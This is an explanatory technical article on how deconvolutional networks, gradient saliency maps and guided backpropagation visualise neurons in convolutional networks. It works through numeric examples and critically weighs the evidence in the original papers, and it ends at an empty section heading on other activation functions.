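# How deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation visualise neurons, and why their pictures show a grid

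## How a convolutional network processes an image, and how a signal is sent back to the pixels

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into numbers, usually one score for each kind of object it can recognise. It computes them through a stack of layers whose weights are learned from labelled examples. The final scores are easy to interpret, but the many values computed along the way are not. Deconvolutional networks (deconvnets) and guided backpropagation are two methods for finding out what in an image produced one of those intermediate values. Both start from the chosen value, work back through the layers, and produce a picture of the pixels that raised it. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, date the first methods of this sort for convolutional networks to 2013, when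 Zeiler and Fergus published the deconvnet. A method based on the plain gradient followed a month later, and guided backpropagation, which combines the two, came in 2014. For the lower layers, these pictures often show a regular grid that is not in the photograph.

### One small network

Suppose a convolutional network receives a greyscale image of 10 × 10 pixels. Its first layer is a convolution, which uses a 3 × 3 block of weights called a filter (or kernel). The filter starts in the top left corner of the image. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the nine products and stores the sum. Then the filter moves one pixel to the right and the network repeats the calculation. The filter fits in eight positions across and eight down, so the sums form an 8 × 8 array called a feature map. Each entry in the map is a neuron. Because the nine weights stay the same everywhere,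 all 64 neurons respond to the same local pattern, perhaps a vertical edge, each at its own place in the image.

A layer normally has several filters, each with its own feature map. If this layer has four, a filter in the next layer has one 3 × 3 slice of weights per map, 36 weights in all, and adds the four results together.

Two settings control the size of a map. The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between two outputs. A stride of 2 gives the same numbers as a stride of 1 followed by throwing away every second row and column, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out. Padding is a border of zeros around the input, usually there to keep the maps from shrinking: with one ring of zeros, the 10 × 10 image would give a 10 × 10 map. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, the map has width

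⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The network then applies the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), to the convolution's output, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron "fires" when its value after the ReLU is above zero. Max-pooling then slides a 2 × 2 window over each map with a stride of 2 and keeps only the largest value in each window, which shrinks the maps from 8 × 8 to 4 × 4. A second convolution, with two 3 × 3 filters and another ReLU, produces two 2 × 2 maps. The last layer is fully connected, so each class score is a weighted sum of all eight neurons in these maps, with a separate weight for each neuron. This layer has no sliding filter and outputs no map.

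| Layer | Output | Pixels that can affect one neuron | Pixels between neighbouring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 3 × 3, stride 1, and ReLU | 4 maps of 8 × 8 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
| Max-pooling 2 × 2, stride 2 | 4 maps of 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 | 2 |
| Convolution 3 × 3, stride 1, and ReLU | 2 maps of 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 2 class scores | 10 × 10 | none |

The third column is the receptive field: the region of the image that can affect a given neuron. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network without branches. Every layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the strides before it:

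r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁.

For the second convolution here that is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2·2 = 8. In real networks the receptive field grows quickly. Araujo and colleagues give 195 pixels for the last feature map of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. Neighbouring neurons in that map have receptive fields 32 pixels apart. For a 152-layer ResNet they give 1,507 pixels, wider than the images such networks usually take in. The receptive field therefore contains the pixels that could have affected a neuron, and in a deep layer that may be all of them.

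### The question the pictures answer

Deconvnets and guided backpropagation address the narrower question of which pixels in a given image made a given neuron fire. Two other questions are closely related, and researchers do not always distinguish the three.

One question is which image would excite the neuron most, and answering it requires no photograph. Erhan and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2009, which starts from some input and changes its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's value. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied this procedure to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet. They looked for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the score of the class and the second term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. The result is a synthetic image that relates to the class in general,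 not to any particular photograph.

The other question is which pixels decided the class. This one does concern a given photograph, and the method is nearly the same, except that the signal starts from a class score instead of a neuron in the middle of the network. The answers can still differ a lot. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in front of a fence, and a neuron in the third layer responds to the fence. A correct picture for that neuron shows the fence, even if the fence had no influence on the score for "dog".

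Papers use the term "feature visualization" inconsistently. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses it only for generated images that show what a network or part of a network responds to, and uses "attribution" for the study of which part of an example caused an activation. It acknowledges that earlier work had used "feature visualization" for attribution. A year earlier, Grün and colleagues had used the term for both kinds of method and for experiments that cover up parts of the image.

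### The gradient, and a convolution run backwards

The most direct way to measure how a pixel affects a neuron is to change the pixel slightly and see how much the neuron's value changes. If f is the neuron's value and x is the pixel's value, the derivative ∂f/∂x is the change in f per unit change in x, for very small changes. The derivatives for all the pixels together are the gradient of the neuron's value with respect to the image.

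One could estimate the gradient by changing the pixels slightly, one at a time, but this would take a hundred extra runs of the small network. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all hundred values in a single backward pass. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes starting this pass with a 1 at the chosen neuron and a 0 at every other neuron in its layer. The signal then travels down to the input, and each type of layer has its own rule for passing it on.

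The rule for a convolution is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let the image be five pixels in a row, (1, 3, 2, 0, 1), and let the filter be (1, 2, −1), with stride 1 and no padding. The three outputs are

- 1·1 + 2·3 − 1·2 = 5,
- 1·3 + 2·2 − 1·0 = 7,
- 1·2 + 2·0 − 1·1 = 1.

The same calculation is a multiplication by a matrix C, with one row for each output:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
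|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The gradient of the second output is the second row of C, (0, 1, 2, −1, 0). For example, raising the third pixel from 2 to 2.1 raises the second output from 7 to 7.2. Multiplying the signal (0, 1, 0) by the transpose of C, which is C with its rows and columns exchanged, gives this row. Any other signal is sent back the same way, which is why the operation is called transposed convolution. Dumoulin and Visin make the same point with a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image, where one set of weights defines both the matrix for the forward pass and the transposed matrix for the backward pass.

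With a signal that has several non-zero entries, the operation works like a stamp. Each entry multiplies the filter, the result goes down at that entry's position, and overlapping values add up. Here is what happens to the outputs themselves, (5, 7, 1), on their way back:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × filter | 5 | 10 | −5 | | |
| 7 × filter | | 7 | 14 | −7 | |
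| 1 × filter | | | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 5 | 17 | 10 | −5 | −1 |

Simonyan and colleagues describe this step as a convolution with the flipped filter, which is the same calculation worked out for each pixel that receives the signal. Pixel 3 receives −1 times the first entry, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so the weights appear in reverse order.

The sum also shows why the older name, "deconvolution", is inaccurate. In mathematics, a deconvolution undoes a convolution, so here it would return the original image, (1, 3, 2, 0, 1). The transposed convolution returns (5, 17, 10, −5, −1), which has the right number of pixels but different values. No operation could reliably recover the original image from these three outputs alone, because the image (2, 3, 3, 2, 6) produces exactly the same outputs. Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name for this reason, noting that a transposed convolution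 recovers the input's shape but not its values.

With a stride of 2, the forward pass keeps only the outputs 5 and 1. On the way back, their scaled copies of the kernel start two pixels apart and add up to (5, 10, −4, 2, −1). Pixel 3 now receives two contributions while each of the others receives one, and this unevenness matters for the grid. If the input was padded, the backward pass also computes values for the border of zeros and then drops them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore describes padding in a transposed convolution as applying to the output.

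A ReLU passes the signal back where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. A max-pooling layer sends each window's signal to the position that held the maximum and sends zero to the other positions. The recorded positions of the maxima are called switches. If a pooling window covers the first two outputs of the example, 5 and 7, the maximum is 7, so a returning signal of 1 becomes (0, 1, 0) and the pixels receive (0, 1, 2, −1, 0). Deconvnets and guided backpropagation keep the rules for convolution and pooling and differ from the gradient only at the ReLU, where both block negative returning signals.

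### The gradient saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture. A class score is a complicated function of the image, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The vector w has one entry for each pixel and colour channel. To get a single brightness per pixel, they dropped the signs and took the largest entry across the three channels c:

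M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|.

The gradient saliency map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would change the score most. You can make the same kind of map for a neuron in the middle of the network.

There is some evidence that the bright pixels fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result and entered the boxes in the ImageNet localisation contest of 2013. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. But the segmentation contributed to this result. Its purpose was to spread the map over the rest of the object, since the map might mark only the most telling part. The result therefore supports the rough location of the maps much more than the position of any single bright pixel.

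The map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it. In the five-pixel example, the fourth pixel is 0 and adds nothing to the second output, yet the gradient there is −1. In a purely linear network, the gradient would be the same for every image because it would depend only on the weights. In a network built only from the layers described above, the image affects the gradient only through which ReLUs were positive and which positions max-pooling selected.

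The architecture also affects the picture. Luo and colleagues consider a stack of one-dimensional convolutions whose filters are all (1, 1), with no ReLU. A single 1 sent back through it becomes 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, and after four layers 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Each value is the number of paths from the neuron to that pixel, which is highest in the middle. With more layers the profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the depth, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the depth. In their simulations, networks with random weights and ReLUs produced nearly the same shape. We should therefore expect a picture to be brightest in the middle of the receptive field before knowing anything about the photograph.

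### Backward passes and enlarged maps

The gradient saliency map, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all make pictures with a backward pass, which starts from one neuron and assigns a value to every pixel. An upsampled activation map is simpler and needs only the forward pass. It is a feature map enlarged by interpolation to the size of the image and laid over the photograph. It shows only roughly where in the image a filter responded, because the feature map has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels. In the small network, four numbers would be stretched over a hundred pixels, and the last layer of AlexNet has one number for every 32 pixels in each direction.

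## The deconvolutional network as a probe of a trained network

The deconvnet began as a method for learning features, not for inspecting them. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, set out to learn filters from photographs without any labels. Their model runs in the opposite direction to a convolutional network: it starts with feature maps, convolves each one with a filter, and adds up the results to produce an image. For a greyscale photograph y, feature maps z₁ … z_K and filters f₁ … f_K, the training procedure minimises

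(λ/2) · ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|,

where |zₖ| is the sum of the absolute values in a map. The first term is small when the output looks like the photograph. The second is small when most entries of the maps are zero, so the model has to build the photograph from few pieces. The constant λ sets the balance.

For each photograph, this model searches for the maps with the lowest cost instead of computing them in a forward pass. This search means undoing a convolution, so the name "deconvolutional" was accurate here. A three-layer model trained on photographs of fruit or city streets learned filters that resembled edges in the first layer, corners, T-junctions and curves in the second, and boxes and parallel lines in the third.

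A year later, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max-pooling, and with it the switches. They also required every layer to reproduce the photograph itself, where the earlier model had only required it to reproduce the layer below. From layer L down to the image, the path is

x̂ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ ⋯ F_L z_L,

which applies the operations from right to left. Each F convolves the maps with that layer's filters and adds up the results, and each U is an unpooling step that puts values back where the switches recorded the maxima. If you set every entry of z_L to zero except one, x̂ is a picture of what that one entry adds to the image. Zeiler and colleagues already made such pictures for their four-layer model.

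Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, kept this path but did not train it. They attached a deconvnet layer to each layer of an ordinary convolutional network, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and reused that network's filters. The earlier models searched for feature maps from which the downward path would reproduce the photograph as closely as possible. The probe instead takes its maps from the forward pass of a network trained to name objects, and no part of that training makes the downward path reproduce the photograph.

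### The procedure

To make a picture for one neuron, Zeiler and Fergus proceed as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the switches in every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose a neuron and set all other activations in its layer to zero, including those in the other feature maps.
3. Unpool: put each value at the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else in the window.
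4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed convolution, which amounts to convolving with the filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where a layer has no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

The signal starts with the neuron's activation instead of a 1. This affects only the brightness of the picture, because every later step scales in proportion, so doubling the starting value doubles every pixel. Their network also contained contrast normalisation, which rescales the responses across feature maps. The deconvnet skips this operation on the way back.

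Suppose the forward pass produced this 4 × 4 feature map, and max-pooling uses 2 × 2 windows with a stride of 2. The maximum in each window is in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **3** | 1 |
| Row 3 | **4** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **5** |

The pooled map has 6 and 3 in its top row and 4 and 5 in its bottom row. The switches are the four positions: row 2, column 2; row 2, column 3; row 3, column 1; and row 4, column 4. Now suppose the layers above send back a signal with 2 and −1 in its top row and 0 and 3 in its bottom row. Unpooling gives:

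| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Rectification turns the −1 into 0. Zeiler and Fergus justify this step by arguing that the network's feature maps are never negative after the ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. The 2011 model didn't need this step because its maps could hold positive or negative values.

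Let the layer's filter be a 2 × 2 detector for vertical edges, with 1 and −1 in both rows, and let its input be an image of 5 × 5 pixels. The transposed convolution stamps the filter twice, once multiplied by 2 and once by 3:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
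| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The picture shows two short vertical edges, each bright on the left and dark on the right. It can contain negative values because no rectification follows the last filtering step.

### Where the photograph enters

The backward pass does not use the pixels of the photograph. In the example, the filter set the shape of the edges, the returning signal set their strength, and the switches set their position. If the maximum of the top left window had been in row 1, column 1, the first edge would have moved up and to the left by one pixel. The photograph therefore affects the picture only through the switches, the choice of neuron and the overall brightness. Without switches, the same neuron would give the same picture for every photograph in which it fires, apart from brightness. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), the paper that introduced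 guided backpropagation, concludes that a deconvnet picture depends on an image and so does not directly show what the network has learned.

The switches can carry a lot of information. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer alone records 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 switches for an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. But the picture of a single neuron uses only the switches on the paths between that neuron and the image.

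In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) used the 2011 model to test how much the picture depends on the switches. He projected the 25 strongest activations of a layer back towards the image, first with the true switches and then with substitutes. The true switches gave sharp pictures. Spreading each value evenly over its window blurred them, and putting it at the centre of the window made the edges jitter. A classifier was also less accurate when it worked from the reconstructions made with substitutes. Even with the true switches, one feature map gave quite different pictures for different photographs.

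Zeiler and Fergus found the same dependence in a convolutional network trained on labels, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), some months before their main paper on the deconvnet. This network chose a position in each pooling window at random, with larger activations more likely to be chosen. They sent the third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse back to the pixels. When the positions were chosen this way, the result resembled the one from max-pooling, which showed many of the photograph's edges. When every position was equally likely, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if the change affected the lower layers. Average pooling, which has no maxima to record, left no discernible structure. This is only one photograph, but it agrees with the thesis that the sharp edges of a deconvnet picture depend on positions copied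 from the forward pass.

Zeiler and Fergus describe the result as a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. This description is a little loose, because a black pixel that added nothing to the neuron's value can still receive a strong signal, as it can with the gradient.

They also stress that the pictures are not samples from a model. The 2010 network was used to sample new images by drawing activations at random, according to how often each feature had fired in training, and projecting them down to pixels. The probe involves no randomness, so the same photograph and neuron always produce the same picture.

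The picture is also not an inverse of the forward pass. In the example, pooling discarded the 1 and the 2 in the top row, and unpooling replaced them with zeros. The ReLU had already discarded all negative values, and the transposed convolution does not undo a convolution. Choosing a single neuron removes still more, because the procedure discards the layer's other activations. In the 2013 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus describe the flipped filters as a way to "invert" the convolution, which they change to "approximately invert" in the published 2014 version. In that version, they also name the restriction to one activation at a time as a general shortcoming, since the picture leaves out the joint activity of the layer.

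### What the pictures appeared to show

Zeiler and Fergus applied the probe to an eight-layer network that resembled AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation photographs, which the network had not trained on, and projected each one down separately. They printed the nine resulting pictures next to the corresponding patches of photograph.

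| Layer | What the feature maps appeared to respond to |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Parts more specific to a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

They chose nine activations instead of one to show how much the input can vary while the map still responds strongly. The input varied more in the higher layers. Some pictures also exaggerated parts of the object, such as the eyes and noses of dogs in layer 4.

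The nine patches for one feature map in layer 5 seem to have little in common. Someone who saw only the patches would probably look for a shared object in the foreground and fail to find one. The deconvolutional network's pictures show grass in the background. The main argument for using the backward pass is that it can reveal what the patches alone do not.

Zeiler and Fergus also tracked how the pictures changed during training. Those for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, or passes through the training set, but those for the upper layers settled only after 40 to 50. After seeing aliasing artefacts in the pictures of AlexNet's second layer, they reduced the stride of the first layer from 4 to 2.

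All these descriptions come from people looking at pictures. Choosing the feature maps at random protects against showing only the attractive ones, although the examples discussed were then picked deliberately. The display also includes only the nine strongest activations for each map, so it would not reveal whether a map that responds most strongly to dogs' faces also responds moderately to many other things.

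### The occlusion check

One could test the claim about the grass by covering the grass and checking whether the feature map stops responding. Zeiler and Fergus ran this kind of test on three other photographs. They slid a grey square across each photograph and ran the network again at every position, recording the class probabilities and the total activity of one feature map in layer 5, the one that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They then compared the results with the deconvnet picture for that map.

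For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the deconvolutional network's picture of the strongest feature map showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball remained visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In one labelled "Afghan hound", the strongest map responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

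The test is valuable because it uses only forward passes, so an error in the deconvnet's rules for switches and ReLUs could not have produced the agreement. For these three feature maps, the picture showed a region that the map's activation depended on. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this validated their other pictures as well, but three photographs are weak evidence for that.

The test also cannot verify the detail in the pictures, because the grey square can only confirm a location to within its own size. A featureless blob over the dog's face would have passed as well as a sharp drawing of its eyes and nose. In addition, the test measured the activity of the entire feature map, summed over all positions, whereas each picture starts from one neuron. Finally, a grey square is unusual in a photograph and has four edges of its own, so some of the change in activity may come from the square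 rather than from what it hides.

The car and the hound also count against the paper's claim that, because the network was trained to tell classes apart, the pictures implicitly show which parts of the image are discriminative. The text on the car excited the strongest map, but the class score depended more on another part of the image. As with the dog and the fence, a picture for one neuron need not show what decided the class.

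### Backpropagation with a different rule at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as the gradient. Their proof takes each type of layer in turn. Let f be the value of the chosen neuron, Xₙ the input to layer n, Gₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ the gradient with respect to that input, and Rₙ the deconvnet's reconstruction of Xₙ.

| Layer | Gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
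| Convolution with filter K | Gₙ = Gₙ₊₁ ∗ flipped K | Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ ∗ flipped K |
| Max-pooling | Gₙ₊₁ at the position of the maximum, 0 elsewhere | Rₙ₊₁ at the position in the switch, 0 elsewhere |
| ReLU | Gₙ₊₁ where Xₙ > 0, 0 elsewhere | Rₙ₊₁ where Rₙ₊₁ > 0, 0 elsewhere |

The gradient and the deconvnet follow the same rules for convolution and max-pooling, so two signals that start out equal stay equal through those layers. They can diverge only at a ReLU, where the gradient uses the forward mask and the deconvnet uses the backward mask. The proof does not cover contrast normalisation, which Zeiler and Fergus list in the 2014 version as a second difference from backpropagation.

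In the 4 × 4 example, the deconvnet removed the returning −1 at a neuron whose forward value was 3. The gradient would have kept the −1, because that neuron was active. The −2 in column 3 of the picture would then have become −3, and column 4 would have received a 1 in rows 2 and 3.

In the opposite case, a positive signal arrives at a silent neuron, and the deconvnet passes it on while the gradient blocks it. This is uncommon directly below a max-pooling layer, because unpooling sends the signal only to maxima, and a maximum is zero only if the entire window was silent. The switches therefore block many of the signals that the forward mask would block. But layers 3 and 4 of Zeiler and Fergus's network have no pooling after them, so a positive signal can pass back through any silent neuron in those layers.

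A gradient can be computed for a neuron in any layer, including the class scores of a fully connected layer, and Simonyan and colleagues concluded from this that gradient-based pictures generalise the deconvnet. Gradients do apply to more layers, but neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's, so a deconvnet picture is not in general the derivative of the neuron's value. In a footnote to the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus report that they had also tried the forward mask and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". They give no measurement of clarity, and a clearer picture may still be a less accurate account of what made the neuron fire.

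## Guided backpropagation and the three rules for passing a ReLU

A deconvnet picture depends on the photograph mainly through the switches, and a network without max-pooling has no switches. Jost Tobias Springenberg and three colleagues at the University of Freiburg built such a network in 2014. Their paper *Striving for Simplicity* describes the network and introduces guided backpropagation as a way to visualise its neurons.

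Their main question was whether a convolutional network needs max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2, which shrinks the map by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network misclassified 9.08% of the test images, compared with 9.74% for the version with max-pooling. Because the replacement added weights, they also trained a control with both the extra convolutions and max-pooling, which misclassified 9.31%. Their larger network for ImageNet has twelve convolutional layers, four of which have strides above 1 that multiply to 32. Its error was 41.2%, slightly higher than AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth of the weights.

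With no switches to record, Springenberg and colleagues left out the photograph and made one deconvnet picture per filter. The pictures for the first three layers showed clear patterns, although Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors usually found in the first layer, appeared only in the third. The pictures for higher layers had no sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to invariance, saying that a neuron in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, but a neuron in a high layer responds to many different-looking patterns that no single picture can represent.

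A picture for a high layer therefore has to use information from a particular photograph. In a network without max-pooling, the forward pass still records which ReLUs had a positive input, and the gradient already uses this record as its forward mask. Guided backpropagation applies both this mask and the deconvnet's backward mask.

### The rules in one notation

Let x be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and let g be the signal that returns to it from the layer above. A bracket such as [x > 0] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

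| Method | Mask | Signal sent down |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Forward | g · [x > 0] |
| Deconvnet | Backward | g · [g > 0] |
| Guided backpropagation | Forward and backward | g · [x > 0] · [g > 0] |

Here are the three rules applied to a feature map of 3 × 3 neurons:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 1, −1, 5 | 2, −5, −7 | −3, 2, 4 |
| Returning signal g | −2, 3, −1 | 6, −3, 1 | 2, −1, 3 |
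| Gradient | −2, 0, −1 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 3 |
| Deconvnet | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |

The gradient and the deconvnet each keep five of the nine entries, but they have only two in common, the 6 and the 3 in the bottom right corner. Guided backpropagation keeps only those two.

A negative returning signal means that raising this neuron's activation would lower that of the neuron under study. Springenberg and colleagues block such signals because they want to show what excites a neuron. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) give another reason in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel can raise a neuron's activation by suppressing a feature that would lower it, so the pixel is evidence that this feature is absent. Far more features are absent from an image than present, so they argue that a picture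 is easier to read if it leaves out the evidence for absence.

The masks apply at every ReLU on the way down. Between two ReLUs, the negative weights of a transposed convolution turn positive signals into negative ones, which the next backward mask removes. A tutorial on erdem.pl (2022) warns against the common mistake of thinking that guided backpropagation masks a finished gradient picture with a finished deconvnet picture. That would give a different result, because in guided backpropagation a signal blocked halfway down can no longer cancel other signals further down.

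Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* documents the rule above, with the condition x > 0, but the code only blocks signals where x < 0, so it lets a positive signal through when x is exactly zero. This should rarely matter for an ordinary photograph, but x can be zero over a uniformly black area if the filters have no constant term.

### A neuron that never changes

Consider a neuron that depends on a single pixel x:

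f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1).

The two inner terms always cancel, so f(x) equals 1 for every pixel value x, and its gradient is 0. Written as a network, f has two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x), and an output neuron that adds a with weight 1, b with weight −1 and a constant of 1.

Suppose x is 3. A signal of 1 starts at the output and passes back through the outer ReLU, because that ReLU's input was positive (it was 1). The signal reaches a as 1 and b as −1. In the gradient, both signals pass because both neurons were active, and they sum to 0 at the pixel. In guided backpropagation, the backward mask removes the −1, so the pixel receives 1.

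| | x = 3 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |

At x = −3 both hidden neurons output 0, so the forward mask stops the signal in guided backpropagation, while the deconvnet still returns 1. The misunderstood version, which masks the finished gradient, would have given 0 in every case, so it is a different method from guided backpropagation.

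A bright pixel in such a picture therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is sensitive to that pixel. The 1 reflects a real effect, since raising the pixel raises a, which increases the output. But b decreases the output by the same amount, and guided backpropagation leaves b out.

The opposite error also occurs. The neuron

h(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))

equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so in this range it rises exactly as fast as the pixel and its gradient is 1. The path to the pixel contains two negative weights, which multiply to a positive number. The backward mask acts after the first of them, so guided backpropagation returns 0. This is the case that Joshi and Guerzhoy want to exclude: the pixel raises the output by suppressing something that suppresses the output.

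A trained network is unlikely to contain either of these neurons exactly, but partial cancellation only requires a mixture of positive and negative weights, which trained filters normally have. If b had a weight of −0.9 instead of −1, the gradient for positive x would be 0.1 and guided backpropagation would still return 1. Guided backpropagation matches the gradient whenever no negative signal reaches an active ReLU, for instance if all the weights above the first layer are positive.

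According to Joshi and Guerzhoy, a pixel stands out in the picture only if it is connected to the chosen neuron by a path on which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. In the constant neuron, the path through a meets this condition, but the only path in h does not. Such a path is not always enough, because each neuron adds up its returning signals before the mask applies. If a neuron receives 1 along one path and −2 along another, the sum is −1 and the mask blocks both. As in a deconvnet picture, some pixels can have negative values, and the condition applies only to the positive ones. A pixel with a negative value has a path of the same kind except for the last step, where the weight of the first layer's filter is negative.

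A guided backpropagation picture is thus better read as a map of excitation. It marks pixels connected to the neuron by a chain of active neurons, each of which raises the activation of the next. *Striving for Simplicity*, in a caption, calls the results of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation an "imputed version" of the gradient. To find out whether a neuron would respond to a change in the photograph, you still need to compute the true gradient, or make the change and run the network again.

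### The comparisons

To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues needed a network that could run with and without switches. They took their trained ImageNet network and, without retraining it, replaced its strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling. They then used the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation to visualise the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer and the strongest class score.

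Guided backpropagation produced equally good pictures with and without switches, whereas the deconvnet failed completely without them. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs takes over the role of the switches. This is plausible, because both record where in the photograph something excited the network and keep the returning signal close to those places.

The deconvnet also did worse when it had switches, but this network was not a fair test of it because max-pooling was added only after training. A convolution with a stride of 2 keeps the top left value of each 2 × 2 window, whereas max-pooling keeps the largest. The layers above therefore received larger values than they had learned to process, and the network had never learned to put useful information into the positions of the maxima. Springenberg and colleagues point out that adding pooling late may have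 put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. As a control, they repeated the comparison from the last fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a network close to AlexNet that was trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again produced the cleaner pictures.

The control resolves the objection about pooling, but Springenberg and colleagues still compare the methods by eye, using a few photographs. They say that their change makes the reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but they report no measurement of accuracy and no ratings from independent viewers. Judging by eye may be enough for the deconvnet without switches, since a picture without recognisable structure is of little use. It gives much weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is better than the gradient, which is by definition the correct measure of sensitivity, however noisy it looks.

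The rule itself also causes some of the sharpness. Guided backpropagation blocks every signal that either of the other methods would block at a given ReLU, so fewer signals reach the pixels. Joshi and Guerzhoy say that most of their pictures are black partly for this reason and partly because most pixels hardly affect the output. A sparse picture on a black background looks clean even if the method has removed signals that mattered.

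Later comparisons also rely on visual judgement. Grün and colleagues applied several methods to the network VGG-16, using photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest images. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) show the gradient and guided backpropagation for a 34-layer residual network and a photograph of a building. They call the guided version only "slightly sharper".

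Grün and colleagues also used guided backpropagation to compare four networks, whose error rates on ImageNet ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. They made pictures from photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle, and concluded that the more accurate networks relied on more sharply focused features. Two photographs are weak evidence for this, and the networks also differ in depth, filter size and stride, all of which change the backward pass. A deeper network applies the masks more often, for example, so its pictures might look more focused even if it had learned the same features.

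### Activations other than ReLU

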